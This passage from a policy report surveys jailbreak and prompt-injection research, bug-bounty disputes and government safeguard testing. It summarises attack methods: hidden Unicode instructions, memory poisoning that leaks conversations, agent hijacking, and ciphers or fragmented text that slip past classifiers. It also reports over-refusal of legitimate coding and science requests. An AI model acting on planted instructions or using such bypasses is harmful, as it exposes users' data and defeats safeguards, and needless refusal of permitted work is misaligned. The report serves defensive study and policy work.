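An attacker who gets past the classifiers may receive worse answers than the model normally gives. Claude Opus 4 correctly answered 74.2% of a set of hard science questions in normal use, but only 49% under one jailbreak and 32.3% under another. Cunningham and colleagues find the gap between the two jailbreaks worrying because it suggests that attackers could develop others that do less damage to the answers.

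### Attackers who adapt

The 95% figure came from a fixed set of attacks. A real attacker can study a defence and keep changing the attack until it works. Nasr and colleagues, including researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, retested 12 published defences this way. Most of the defences' designers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded. In the retest, attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

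Two of the defences arrange a model's instructions to keep it on the user's task despite prompt injection. As few as 1% of a standard set of attacks got past them, but over 95% of attacks adapted to the defences did. For MetaSecAlign, which trains a model on examples of prompt injection, the figure rose from 2% to 96%. Three of the four filters tested failed more than 90% of the time, and the fourth failed 71% of the time. MELON, which depends on a check that attackers aren't supposed to know about, failed 76% of the time against an attacker who didn't know about it and 95% against one who did. More than 500 people also attacked the defences in an online competition. In a subset of cases that both people and an automated search attempted, the search succeeded in 69% and the people, taken together, succeeded in all.

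These attackers had large computing budgets, and some could see a filter's confidence score, which a commercial service may well hide. The study tested each defence in isolation and did not include Anthropic's classifiers, so its results don't establish that commercial systems fail nine times in ten. They do mean that a low failure rate on known attacks, which is what developers usually report for their repairs, is poor evidence about new attacks. Nasr and colleagues argue that surviving a test never proves a defence robust.

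### How much effort a jailbreak takes

UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, states that the institute had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. Because its testers keep succeeding, UK AISI measures how long they need. The report compares two leading models released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to get the first to answer questions about biological misuse, and over 7 hours for the second. Part of this fortyfold difference arose because a publicly known jailbreak worked on the first model, while the second required a new one. Stopping public jailbreaks is still useful, because most would-be attackers can't invent their own.

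Safeguards have improved unevenly. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that the same model took about 5 hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. The latest models from different companies took from about 30 minutes to 5 hours to jailbreak. Davies, who leads the UK AISI team that does these tests, attributes the progress mainly to companies' investment in particular safeguards and much less to models becoming more intelligent. Across the models in a public competition, general ability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in resistance to attack.

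Davies calls hours a rough measure, and his team improves its attacks whenever developers improve their defences. In February 2026 UK AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. That spring its testers took about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest chatbot, according to The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*. This is the latest published figure in hours, but it isn't directly comparable with the earlier 7 hours because it concerns cyberattacks and the testers had better tools.

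FAR.AI, a non-profit research group, measures how much money it takes to break a model's safeguards. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) describes 1,500 attacks on each of four models, all combinations of publicly documented techniques. An attack counted as universal if it worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in one subject area, such as chemical weapons. Finding a universal attack cost about $58 on xAI's Grok 4.5 and $278 on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. On Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, FAR.AI found none after spending the equivalent of $14,200. FAR.AI rightly calls its standard a floor, since UK AISI had found universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 before its launch by developing its own attacks.

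### Repairing one prompt or a whole class

A developer can quickly block the exact prompt that someone reported, but an attacker only has to reword it. Blocking the underlying technique is more useful because it also stops variations of the prompt. Closing the whole class of jailbreaks would mean stopping every technique that could get the same kind of harmful answer, including those nobody has thought of yet. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' trade body, makes a related distinction in its draft rating scale of November 2026. A jailbreak gets the lowest score for scope if it works for only one task or target and nobody can adapt it (Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* describes the scale).

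Anthropic's repair of the Amazon finding blocked one technique. OpenAI's work on GPT-5.6 likewise resolved individual reports, at least for a while, but not the whole class of attacks. OpenAI reproduces each reported jailbreak, mitigates it and tests again, and it used the equivalent of 700,000 hours of graphics processor time to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. The security company Penligent, summarising OpenAI's safety documentation, writes that UK AISI still found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch. OpenAI mitigated those attacks, but UK AISI expected further testing to uncover similar ones.

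A classifier learns from examples and may miss an attack that doesn't resemble them. When it does, there is no faulty line of code to correct. The number of possible attacks is also enormous. In one exercise with the company Gray Swan, UK AISI identified 62,000 vulnerabilities in AI agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools), too many to sensibly repair one at a time.

Prompt injection may be easier to contain through the design of the system around the model. CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, plans its actions from the user's request alone, so text from outside can't change the plan. This guarantees protection against some attacks, though CaMeL completes somewhat fewer tasks than an unprotected system. It doesn't help against jailbreaks, in which the user is the attacker.

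There is little public evidence on how long repairs last, and most of it comes from developers. A repair can disappear when the developer retrains or replaces the model, so OpenAI checked GPT-6 Astra against jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing. OpenAI also reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in the company's own cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a substantial improvement, but it may not hold against attackers who adapt.

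Outside testers often can't confirm a repair either. After UK AISI reported its six-hour jailbreak, OpenAI updated the safeguards several times, but UK AISI couldn't verify how well the final version worked, according to the technology news site The Decoder. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) advises organisations to check that a fix hasn't introduced new problems. With safeguards, the most common new problem is probably that the model refuses harmless requests.

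### Refusals of legitimate work

Anthropic's 2026 system refuses about one ordinary request in 2,000, or 500 a day for a service that handles a million. The 0.38-point increase in the first study would add 3,800 refusals a day to the same service. The improvement is smaller than this comparison implies, because the 2025 design refused only 0.073% of requests, or 730 a day, when Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt it. The probe also flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did, so a chemist would probably notice the refusals far more than someone planning a holiday.

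UK AISI suggests that safeguards are easier to build for subjects with few innocent uses. Cybersecurity has many, since defenders looking for vulnerabilities to fix ask much the same questions as attackers looking for ones to exploit. For this reason, Anthropic's repair to Fable 5 caused extra refusals in routine coding. The Decoder's *The US government may be asking Anthropic the impossible* reports that security specialists had dismissed some of the model's safeguards as overkill on the day it launched.

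Developers can reduce refusals of harmless requests by varying the safeguards by user. OpenAI offers GPT-5.5 to the public with standard safeguards, to verified defenders with more precise ones, and for specialised work, such as authorised attacks on a client's network, in a still more permissive version. This shifts part of the problem from recognising harmful requests to recognising trustworthy people, and it does little for a volunteer who maintains free software and can't easily prove they are trustworthy. Better training may also reduce refusals without weakening safeguards. OpenAI claims that Astra handles harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol and refuses fewer harmless ones.

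### Layered defence

OpenAI's version of defence in depth combines the model's trained refusals, classifiers that monitor the conversation, and later checks meant to detect and disrupt abuse. Sharma and colleagues compare the arrangement to slices of Swiss cheese with holes in different places.

Extra layers of safeguards help only if they miss different attacks. If three layers each miss one attack in ten, one in a thousand gets through all three when their mistakes are independent, but one in ten gets through when they all miss the same attacks. Real systems fall somewhere between. Cunningham and colleagues found that combining a probe with a separate classifier stopped more attacks than combining two separate classifiers, apparently because the probe and classifier made different mistakes. Nasr and colleagues found that adding more filters of a similar kind didn't stop their adaptive attacks.

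Even a safeguard that fails only once in a thousand attempts gives little protection against an attacker who can try a thousand times, because the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is about 63%. Monitoring accounts is therefore useful even if it never blocks an answer, because a developer that notices hundreds of failed attempts can suspend the account or, as OpenAI does with higher-risk accounts, apply stricter safeguards. For prompt injection, the outermost layer of protection is limiting what the model may do, as David C recommended.

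Layering safeguards helps least for models with published weights because, as UK AISI notes, anyone running a copy can switch off its monitors and remove its refusals.

### From the laboratory to real misuse

A test measures what its testers managed in the time they had. UK AISI's testers are experts, and OpenAI has given them help that a criminal wouldn't have. For tests of its biological safeguards, OpenAI supplied unreleased prototypes, versions of the model with some guardrails removed, internal policy guidance and the reasoning of its monitoring systems. It also switched off some protections and enforcement. A novice would need far longer than 7 hours, and might lose their account first. But once one person finds a universal jailbreak and shares it, others can use it, and no laboratory test can predict how often that will happen.

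The tests also measure answers rather than harm. Researchers typically count a jailbreak as successful if the answer is about as detailed as one from a model without safeguards. UK AISI warns that its measure doesn't capture whether the information is accurate or whether a novice could use it. No one has a reliable count of successful misuse either, because monitors miss the jailbreaks that work best.

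The potential gain to attackers from a jailbreak is changing too. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra completed UK AISI's hardest simulated attack on a company network, with GPT-6.2 Astra taking just over five hours without human help. UK AISI ran the test with the safeguards off and nobody defending the network, so the result doesn't show how easily an attacker could get past Astra's safeguards. It does suggest that a successful jailbreak would be more useful to an attacker than a year earlier, and that safeguards with the same failure rate now leave more risk.

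A repair may also send attackers to another model. According to FAR.AI's figures, someone refused by Fable 5 could find a Grok 4.5 jailbreak for less than $60. If Grok can do the same job, repairing Fable 5 prevents little harm. If Fable 5 is considerably more capable, the repair delays harm until other models catch up, giving defenders time to prepare. UK AISI calls this period an adaptation buffer. Safeguards on the most capable models can therefore be worth having even if they all eventually fail.

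### What "fix before release" could require

A rule requiring developers to fix serious flaws before release works well for bugs in the software around a model, including the code that runs its safeguards. It can also cover jailbreaks that are already public. FAR.AI's proposed minimum standard requires a model only to withstand publicly documented attacks, and the results for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol suggest that a developer willing to invest in safeguards can meet that standard.

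Developers cannot eliminate universal jailbreaks as a class, or prompt injection in any model that reads strangers' text and can act on it. They can only make these flaws harder to exploit or limit the damage. A rule that defined "fixed" to mean that nobody can jailbreak the model, a demand made in the dispute over Fable 5, would have blocked every system in which UK AISI has found a universal jailbreak. If the rule required only that the reported prompt stop working, a developer could comply without making anyone much safer.

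A more useful rule would require a model to withstand a stated amount of expert effort in a stated area, such as biological weapons, with someone other than the developer doing the retest. It would also need to limit refusals of legitimate requests, since a model that refuses everything would pass any jailbreak test. The amount of effort would be hard to set, because the hours needed to break a model depend heavily on the attacker, and a model that resists for 7 hours in December may last only one hour by March if a better technique appears. The rule would therefore have to keep applying to a hosted model after release, with repeated tests and a duty to respond to new reports. If the developer publishes the model's weights, it can meet the standard only before release.

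## Flaws that AI companies fixed and flaws they declined to fix, 2023 to 2026

When an outside researcher reports a flaw and no government is involved, the company that made the system decides whether the flaw is real, how serious it is and whether to do anything about it. As with ordinary software, the researcher can put pressure on the company mainly by publishing the flaw. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft all publish rules on which reports they accept, and they pay rewards, called bounties, for some reports. Many disputes are about whether those rules cover a report.

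### What the companies accept

All four companies treat bugs in the software around a model much like other software bugs, but they handle jailbreaks differently. OpenAI excludes jailbreaks from its security bounty because model safety problems "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed" and often need substantial research. Someone who gets ChatGPT to write malicious code can report it on a feedback form but earns nothing. Anthropic, which revised its bounty rules in May 2026, also excludes jailbreaks and asks people to report them by email.

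A flaw is much more likely to qualify for a reward if it harms someone other than the person typing. Google (2023) excluded jailbreaks in a user's own session but accepted prompt injections that a victim couldn't see and that changed the victim's account. Google reorganised its rules in October 2025, and according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, the new programme excludes prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment issues, though Google still wants people to report them. But the programme's most serious category, as TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties* describes it, is an attack that changes the victim's account or data "with a clear security impact". A researcher will therefore probably earn nothing for showing only that Google's assistant Gemini follows hidden text, but may well be rewarded for showing that the text makes Gemini delete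 a victim's files.

Microsoft's published severity criteria for AI flaws resemble Red Hat's. Red Hat rates a flaw critical if an attacker can easily use it to read or change other people's data without any action by the victim, and one step lower if the victim has to take part. In 2025 the security company Aim Security showed that an email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for office work, leak the recipient's data without the recipient clicking anything. Microsoft rated the flaw critical and fixed it on its own servers.

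In March 2026 OpenAI opened a second bounty for safety problems that don't count as security vulnerabilities. It covers attacks in which hidden text hijacks a user's agent, if they work at least half the time. OpenAI may also reward other flaws if the finder shows a direct path to harm and specific steps to fix the flaw. A severe flaw of this kind may therefore earn no reward if the finder can't show how to fix it.

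Anthropic and OpenAI do pay for some jailbreaks, but participants in their programmes sign non-disclosure agreements. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) offers up to $35,000 for a universal jailbreak that gets detailed answers to a set of harmful biology questions. In July 2026 OpenAI doubled its reward for universal biological jailbreaks to $50,000. Anthropic's participants need its consent to publish even a jailbreak it has already fixed. These restrictions keep dangerous techniques from spreading, but also stop outsiders from learning how many jailbreaks the companies receive or how long they take to fix them.

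| Company | What its public bounties cover | What happens to jailbreak reports | Who rates severity, and how | When a finder may publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Security vulnerabilities and, since March 2026, hijacked agents and some other abuse | Private biology programme; otherwise a feedback form | OpenAI, starting from a standard list that it can depart from | With OpenAI's permission, which it aims to give within 90 days |
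| Anthropic | Vulnerabilities in its infrastructure and code | Private biology programme, a programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5, or email | Anthropic, with a draft scale for cyber jailbreaks | After written confirmation from Anthropic, with no set time limit |
| Google | Security flaws and some abuse, especially attacks on other users | Separate reporting channels, normally without a reward | A Google panel, using one reward table | Google has said it expects to be held to the 90-day standard it applies to others |
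| Microsoft | Flaws in its Copilot assistants and critical flaws in its online services | Normally excluded unless someone other than the attacker suffers | Microsoft, using published criteria for AI | After a fix, with no set time limit |

Each company judges reports about its own products. OpenAI can change a flaw's priority at its sole discretion, though it promises a detailed explanation when it lowers one. Google has had trouble rating jailbreaks. Its *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* describes planned grants for selected researchers to study jailbreaks, partly to develop objective ways to judge their impact and recognise duplicates.

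Even a flaw that a company fixes may leave no public record. OpenAI generally gives public identifying numbers to vulnerabilities in software it distributes, but not to problems on its own servers, where it runs ChatGPT (OpenAI, 2025). Microsoft gave the Copilot email flaw a number, although its customers had nothing to install.

### Reasons for leaving a flaw in place

One common reason companies give for not fixing a flaw is that the user is responsible. In September 2025 Viktor Markopoulos, a researcher at the security company FireTail, told Google about a way to hide instructions from Gemini's users. Unicode, the standard computers use to represent text, includes characters that screens don't display but language models can read. An attacker can use these characters to put instructions in an email or calendar invitation. The recipient sees nothing unusual, but Gemini may act on them.

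Google declined to treat this as a security bug, saying an attacker could use it only for social engineering, or tricking people. Markopoulos replied that ChatGPT, Claude and Microsoft Copilot had resisted the same technique, apparently because they cleaned their input. FireTail then published the finding so that Google's customers could protect themselves. Google's reason is weak because even people who have learned to distrust suspicious messages can't inspect text they can't see. A filter for these characters is fairly easy to build, though a crude one would break the flag emoji of England, Scotland and Wales, which use the same characters.

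The same reason is much stronger when a user knowingly accepts a risk. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, has a mode in which it edits files without asking each time. Other software on the computer may then run the altered files. Anthropic considers whoever turned the mode on responsible for that risk. That is reasonable if the warning is clear, because the person who takes the risk also gets the convenience. Anthropic may pay $100 for a report that leads it to add a warning to its documentation instead of changing the product.

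In 2026, Anthropic and the security company OX Security disagreed about the security of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic created for connecting models to other software. OX reported that Anthropic's official code for MCP would run any command an application gave it, so an outsider who could influence the application's settings might take over the computer. Anthropic replied that this was expected behaviour and that developers who used the code had to check what they passed to it. OX argued that a single change to the shared code would protect everyone who built on it. Anthropic did not change the design, and the makers of several affected products released their own fixes.

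Anthropic's position had some merit, because starting a program on the user's computer is part of what this code is for. But the people at risk were mostly users of other companies' products, who hadn't chosen the design and probably didn't know about it. When many developers make the same mistake with a component, it usually takes less work to make the component safer than to fix the mistake in each product.

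Companies also reject reports of flaws that affect only the user making the request. In January 2026 John Russell, a security engineer, published several findings about Copilot that Microsoft had declined to treat as vulnerabilities. He had got the assistant to reveal its standing instructions, accept file types it was supposed to reject and run commands inside its isolated workspace. Microsoft answered that a report may fall outside its criteria if nobody crosses a security boundary or if the effects stay within the requesting user's own environment. Russell pointed out that Anthropic's Claude had refused the same methods, which suggests that Microsoft could have blocked them but doesn't show that they endangered anyone. OpenAI likewise calls running commands inside ChatGPT's isolated workspace an intended feature. This reason for rejecting a report no longer holds once someone finds a way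 out of the workspace or into another user's data.

Companies can also reject a report because they can't reproduce the flaw. Anthropic requires working steps and may close theoretical reports or false alarms that an AI wrote, which seems fair when such reports take so little effort to produce. But language models don't respond the same way every time, so an attempt to reproduce a real flaw can fail. OpenAI's requirement that an attack work half the time would exclude a prompt injection that works one time in five. An attacker who keeps trying will probably succeed with that injection, so the threshold is a poor way to decide which flaws to fix, though it may be a sensible way to decide which reports earn a payment.

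Companies also decline to fix flaws on the ground that they add no marginal risk. OpenAI excludes jailbreaks that only produce rude language or information that is easy to find with a search engine. This is a good reason if the company names the alternative and compares the two fairly, but it is much harder to assess when the evidence is private. VPN Central's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass* reports that after Pliny, a well-known jailbreaker, claimed to have bypassed Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic said it had found no evidence that anyone had got past its strongest safeguards to produce genuinely dangerous content. 0DIN, a bounty programme that buys jailbreaks of many companies' models, claimed that it already had 11 for Fable 5. 0DIN has an interest in making jailbreaks look common, and Anthropic in making them look harmless. Outsiders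 also can't conclude much from a count of 11 without knowing what the jailbreaks produced.

Sometimes nobody knows how to fix the flaw. For *Securing the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) used a trained classifier to find 312,868 security discussions on GitHub and Hugging Face, two sites where developers share code and models. They read a sample of 753 and identified 32 kinds of problem and 24 kinds of solution. Problems with models and data often had no concrete solution, and the fixes people offered were often indirect. Cattell and colleagues note that better training data won't remove flaws built into a model's design, and that reports of such flaws are often treated as out of scope or low priority.

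A company that has no fix for a flaw has good reason not to promise one, but it can still mitigate the flaw or warn users. It may also be right to stop fixing individual cases while it looks for a broader fix. In May 2026 Anthropic was working on a general fix for attacks that got around Claude Code's requests for permission to run commands. It still accepted reports of such attacks but warned that it would probably close them as duplicates, so a closed report does not always mean that the company has refused to fix the flaw.

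### Refusals that companies reversed

In May 2024 the security researcher Johann Rehberger told OpenAI that a malicious document or web page could plant false information in ChatGPT's memory, which carries details from one conversation to the next. OpenAI closed the report, calling the problem a safety issue and not a security vulnerability. Rehberger then built a demonstration in which a web page planted an instruction that made ChatGPT's Mac application send the user's later conversations to an attacker. That September OpenAI fixed the application so that it could no longer send out conversations this way, but Rehberger said that outside content could still plant false memories.

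In October 2025, Rehberger reported to Anthropic that hidden instructions could make Claude upload a user's files to an attacker's account through Anthropic's file service. Anthropic closed the report within about an hour as a model safety issue, which its bug bounty didn't cover. Five days later it acknowledged that such data theft was in scope and that it had closed the report by mistake. The flaw remained, and in January 2026 the security company PromptArmor used much the same method to take files from Claude Cowork, a newer Anthropic product.

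In both cases the company first treated the problem as a matter of what the model said, and later accepted that it was a way to steal data. Prompt injection often involves both problems. A finder with the time and skill to build a full demonstration can get the report moved to the right team, but one who shows only that the model follows an outsider's instructions may not. The rules therefore favour professional researchers over ordinary users who notice something wrong.

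### What legal protection finders have

Most of these policies include a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against people who follow the rules. OpenAI explicitly extends its promise to research on model problems, including jailbreaks, even though its security bounty doesn't pay for reports of them. Anthropic's position is less clear, because its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) welcomes reports of jailbreaks but excludes adversarial testing of its models from the vulnerabilities it covers. The safe harbour protects research done "in accordance with" the policy, and Anthropic decides whether a finder acted in good faith.

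A researcher may lose protection by setting a deadline for publication. Both companies require disclosures to be unconditional and withhold safe harbour from anyone who makes threats. They presumably have extortion in mind, but a researcher who announces that she will publish in 90 days, as Project Zero routinely does, can't be certain that they won't treat her deadline as a threat. OpenAI gives itself more freedom when it finds flaws in other companies' products. Its *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) allows it to publish without the vendor's consent in some circumstances.

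A company's promise also binds only that company. In 2022 the US Department of Justice told its prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the main federal hacking law, but the policy concerns security flaws and doesn't clearly cover someone who tests a model for bias. In 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to recommend exempting research on AI trustworthiness from the law against bypassing digital locks, because it thought the researchers' difficulties came largely from other causes, such as companies' terms of service. Anthropic promises not to sue people who find flaws, but it doesn't promise to leave their accounts open, and a jailbreak researcher who loses access to the model can't continue the work. People in its private jailbreak programme avoid this problem because Anthropic gives them special access for testing.

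Disclose.io's *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026) examined ten bills, four of them already law, in seven states. None created an offence for researchers, and none protected authorised security research carried out with the help of an AI model. Disclose.io, which campaigns for such protection, infers that developers will refuse more legitimate security requests as a result. It recommends Connecticut's definition of a cyberattack, which covers only unauthorised access or access beyond what the owner allowed.

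### When several companies have the same flaw

Models from different companies often learn from similar data by similar methods, so one attack may work on many of them. Companies can still fix some shared flaws separately. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, described how to recover part of a commercial model by sending it carefully chosen requests. The researchers told the affected companies, including OpenAI and Google, and delayed publication while the companies changed their services. The companies mostly fixed the flaw by limiting the information their services returned, which each could do on its own.

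Disclosure is harder to coordinate when a jailbreak works on five companies' models. Anthropic promises never to restrict a finder's reports to other companies, but the finder still has to decide when to publish. If each company had an 80% chance of fixing its model within 90 days, independently of the others, the chance that all five would do so is only about one in three. Publishing on day 90 would therefore usually expose some company's users, but waiting for all five fixes would let the slowest company delay publication for everyone.

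Longpre and colleagues suspect that competition discourages developers from sharing such reports with each other, so someone who reports a flaw to only one company may leave other companies' users exposed. Members of the Frontier Model Forum agreed in 2025 to exchange information about vulnerabilities, but outsiders can't check how often they do, and smaller developers don't belong to the forum.

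Responsibility is also unclear when different companies supply the model, the connecting software and the finished product. Each can truthfully say that another could have prevented the harm, as happened with MCP. It makes sense to start with whichever company can protect the most users at the lowest cost, but none of the four companies' policies requires it to take that responsibility.

### Proposals for handling reports better

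Cattell and colleagues propose Coordinated Flaw Disclosure. Developers would state what each model is for in its model card, a public description of the model, and an adjudication process would decide whether a report revealed a genuine flaw. Ordinary software has a partial precedent. If the Apache Software Foundation and a finder disagree over whether a flaw in an Apache project should get a public number, the finder can appeal to MITRE, the organisation that manages the numbering system.

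Adjudication would help in disputes like those over Gemini and Copilot, where the companies judged complaints about their own products. It would also make it harder for a developer to dismiss evidence of bias as normal error. But the adjudicators would need access to the model and perhaps to private test results, and they would still judge the model against a statement of purpose that the developer wrote.

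*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) concentrates on how reports of flaws reach companies. It recommends standard report forms and rules of conduct for researchers, and asks developers to accept reports of a wide range of flaws and protect the people who submit them. It also proposes a centre that would pass reports to every affected company, much as CERT/CC does for software. This would suit flaws that affect several companies' systems, though each additional recipient could leak a flaw before it is fixed.

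FLARE-AI, released in June 2026, is an attempt to build part of this system. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 existing reporting systems and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Many AI researchers didn't know where to report a flaw. Only three of the 12 systems accepted anonymous reports, nine allowed public disclosure and eight coordinated with other organisations. OpenAI's security form had seven fields, while the one from MITRE's AI security project had 53. Only CERT/CC and Google asked whether the finder had published the flaw or was about to, although recipients said this was critical for deciding what to handle first.

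FLARE-AI begins with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could exploit it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it does involve such material, FLARE-AI directs the finder to the proper authorities, because even possessing the evidence may be illegal. Otherwise, the later questions depend on the first two answers. The finder must complete six fields and can complete up to 30. The finder can keep the finished report or send it in a machine-readable format to several developers, coordinators and public databases at once.

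This should save finders much work. Security researchers tried early versions by reporting real flaws they had found before, and the designers then clarified confusing terms and added missing options. Longpre and colleagues haven't yet measured whether FLARE-AI leads to more reports or faster repairs. The system is voluntary, and each company still decides what to do about the reports it receives. Markopoulos, for example, had already reported a reproducible flaw to the right company, Google, and a better form would not have obliged it to fix the flaw.

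## Government testing and voluntary fixes, August 2024 to May 2026

Government testers see far more of an unreleased model than independent researchers such as Markopoulos or Rehberger, but have had no more power to make a company fix it. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic each agreed to let the US AI Safety Institute, now CAISI, test their models. The agreements covered joint safety assessments and research into reducing risks, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. UK AISI, which had begun testing models before release by February 2024, also needs developers' consent. The two institutes published results from joint pre-release tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024 and of OpenAI's o1 in December, according to UK AISI's announcements.

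After the change of government, CAISI renegotiated the American agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. On 5 May 2026 the Commerce Department announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. These let CAISI test the companies' models before and after release and do related research, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. Some of the testing can take place in classified settings. UK AISI announced a partnership with Microsoft on the same day. It had extended its work with Google DeepMind in December 2025.

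All of this is voluntary. A tester can report a flaw and argue that it is serious, but the developer decides whether to fix it and when to launch. At OpenAI, an internal safety advisory group uses a confidential report to judge whether the safeguards are good enough. The public sees only a summary of that report.

### What the testers receive and report

Testers measure what a model can do and how well its safeguards work. In a capability test, they might check whether the model can break into a simulated company network. They often use a version that refuses less, so that refusals don't hide its abilities. In a safeguard test, they try to get harmful help from the system the public will use. Safeguard tests find the flaws a developer might repair, while capability tests help establish how severe those flaws are. For GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, CAISI tested cyber and biological capabilities,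 and UK AISI tested cyber capabilities and safeguards.

CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on unreleased models. That total doesn't show how many of the evaluations tested safeguards or how many repairs followed.

Testers need more than access to a model to test its safeguards well. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) says the company gave testers versions of its models that ranged from unprotected to fully guarded, so they could develop an attack on an easy target and then adapt it to harder ones. Anthropic also gave them the design of its safeguards, a record of known vulnerabilities and the specific requests it prohibits. Testers could see the classifiers' scores in real time, which showed them whether each change to an attack had brought it closer to success. The two sides were in touch every day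 at critical stages.

OpenAI gave UK AISI similar access for its biological tests. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), OpenAI said that outside assessors of o3, a later model than o1, had received both early versions and the final launch candidates. Access to the final version matters because a developer may change the model or its safeguards after testers have finished with an early one.

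### The ChatGPT Agent vulnerabilities

The fastest repair on record was to ChatGPT Agent, which browses websites and operates a computer for its user. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025) reports that CAISI studied the product before its launch in July 2025 and attacked it afterwards. CAISI found two conventional vulnerabilities. In some circumstances, a skilled attacker could have used them to take over the computer systems the agent could access in that session and impersonate the user on other websites where the user had logged in.

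At first CAISI thought the vulnerabilities were useless to an attacker because other protections in the product blocked their use. It then combined them with agent hijacking, a form of prompt injection in which planted text takes control of an agent. The hijacked agent got past those protections, and the full attack worked about half the time. CAISI used ChatGPT Agent to help find the flaws. CAISI reported the attack immediately, and OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

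By comparison, the vendors that Project Zero dealt with in 2021 took an average of 52 days to fix a flaw. OpenAI had the advantage of hosting the product, and it may have needed to block only one step of the attack. Fixing the conventional vulnerabilities would have stopped the attack even if planted text could still sometimes hijack the agent. OpenAI doesn't say which part it changed or whether CAISI tried the attack again.

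A less persistent tester might have reported the two vulnerabilities as theoretical, and a company could reasonably have closed the report without acting on it. CAISI recognised their severity because its team included specialists in both ordinary cybersecurity and AI agents. But it found them in a product already in use, so the case supports continued testing after release more than testing before it.

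### Repairs to biological safeguards

UK AISI began working on OpenAI's biological safeguards in May 2025 and continued through the launches of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. UK AISI attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and UK AISI attacked again. They met about once a week.

The early rounds used o3 with an older set of safeguards. Over four rounds, UK AISI found seven universal attacks that also worked on early versions of ChatGPT Agent. OpenAI patched all seven, according to its *ChatGPT Agent* system card, the safety document that accompanied the launch. The company added that it "will share our updated system with them for further testing", so it launched the product before UK AISI had finished checking the patches.

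By September UK AISI had sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports. Some of the flaws were gaps in the product's configuration that let harmful material enter or leave without any moderation system checking it. OpenAI could close these with ordinary engineering. For other flaws, it changed how it enforced its policies or trained its classifiers further. It also used UK AISI's universal jailbreaks to measure whether its monitoring had improved.

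OpenAI reports that UK AISI judged the full system to have become substantially stronger. Towards the end, developing a universal attack took sophisticated techniques and set off many moderation flags, so a real attacker would probably have lost the account before finishing. This is a meaningful improvement, but it depends on account bans working, and those were switched off during UK AISI's tests. The overall improvement also doesn't establish whether each of the seven patches held.

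OpenAI's other testers for ChatGPT Agent included 16 people with doctorates relevant to biosafety. They made 179 submissions, of which 16 exceeded OpenAI's internal thresholds for biological risk. Before launch, OpenAI either patched each of these or decided on review that the content was allowed, but it doesn't say how many it patched. FAR.AI tested the product for 40 hours and found three ways through some of its defences, but none through all of them. It considered ChatGPT Agent more resistant than comparable models, but warned that the safeguards relied heavily on a monitor whose failure could undermine the rest.

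### Repairs to Anthropic's classifiers

CAISI and UK AISI tested several versions of Anthropic's classifiers, including those on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, before and after release. The table gives the results as Anthropic reported them on 12 September 2025.

| What the testers found | What Anthropic did |
|---|---|
| Adding a false statement that a human had reviewed the material could get it past the classifiers | Patched the vulnerability |
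| A universal jailbreak encoded harmful exchanges so that the usual detection missed them | Restructured the safeguards to deal with the whole class of attack |
| Ciphers and substituted characters disguised harmful requests | Improved detection of disguised content |
| Universal jailbreaks split harmful text into pieces that looked innocent in a longer passage | Made targeted improvements to its filters |
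| An automated system turned a weak jailbreak into an effective universal one | Was still using the result to improve its safeguards |

The restructuring is the strongest evidence that government testing can lead a developer to do more than block individual prompts. Anthropic concluded that patching the reported jailbreak would leave related attacks open, so it took on the much larger job of changing the design. It doesn't report how long this took or how well the institutes' attacks worked against the new design.

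The automated attack was still a problem when Anthropic published its account. The company described it as a recent discovery "which we are using to improve our safeguards" and did not claim to have fixed it. Anthropic could have left this out, so including it makes the rest of the account somewhat more credible.

### Launches before anyone outside had confirmed the repair

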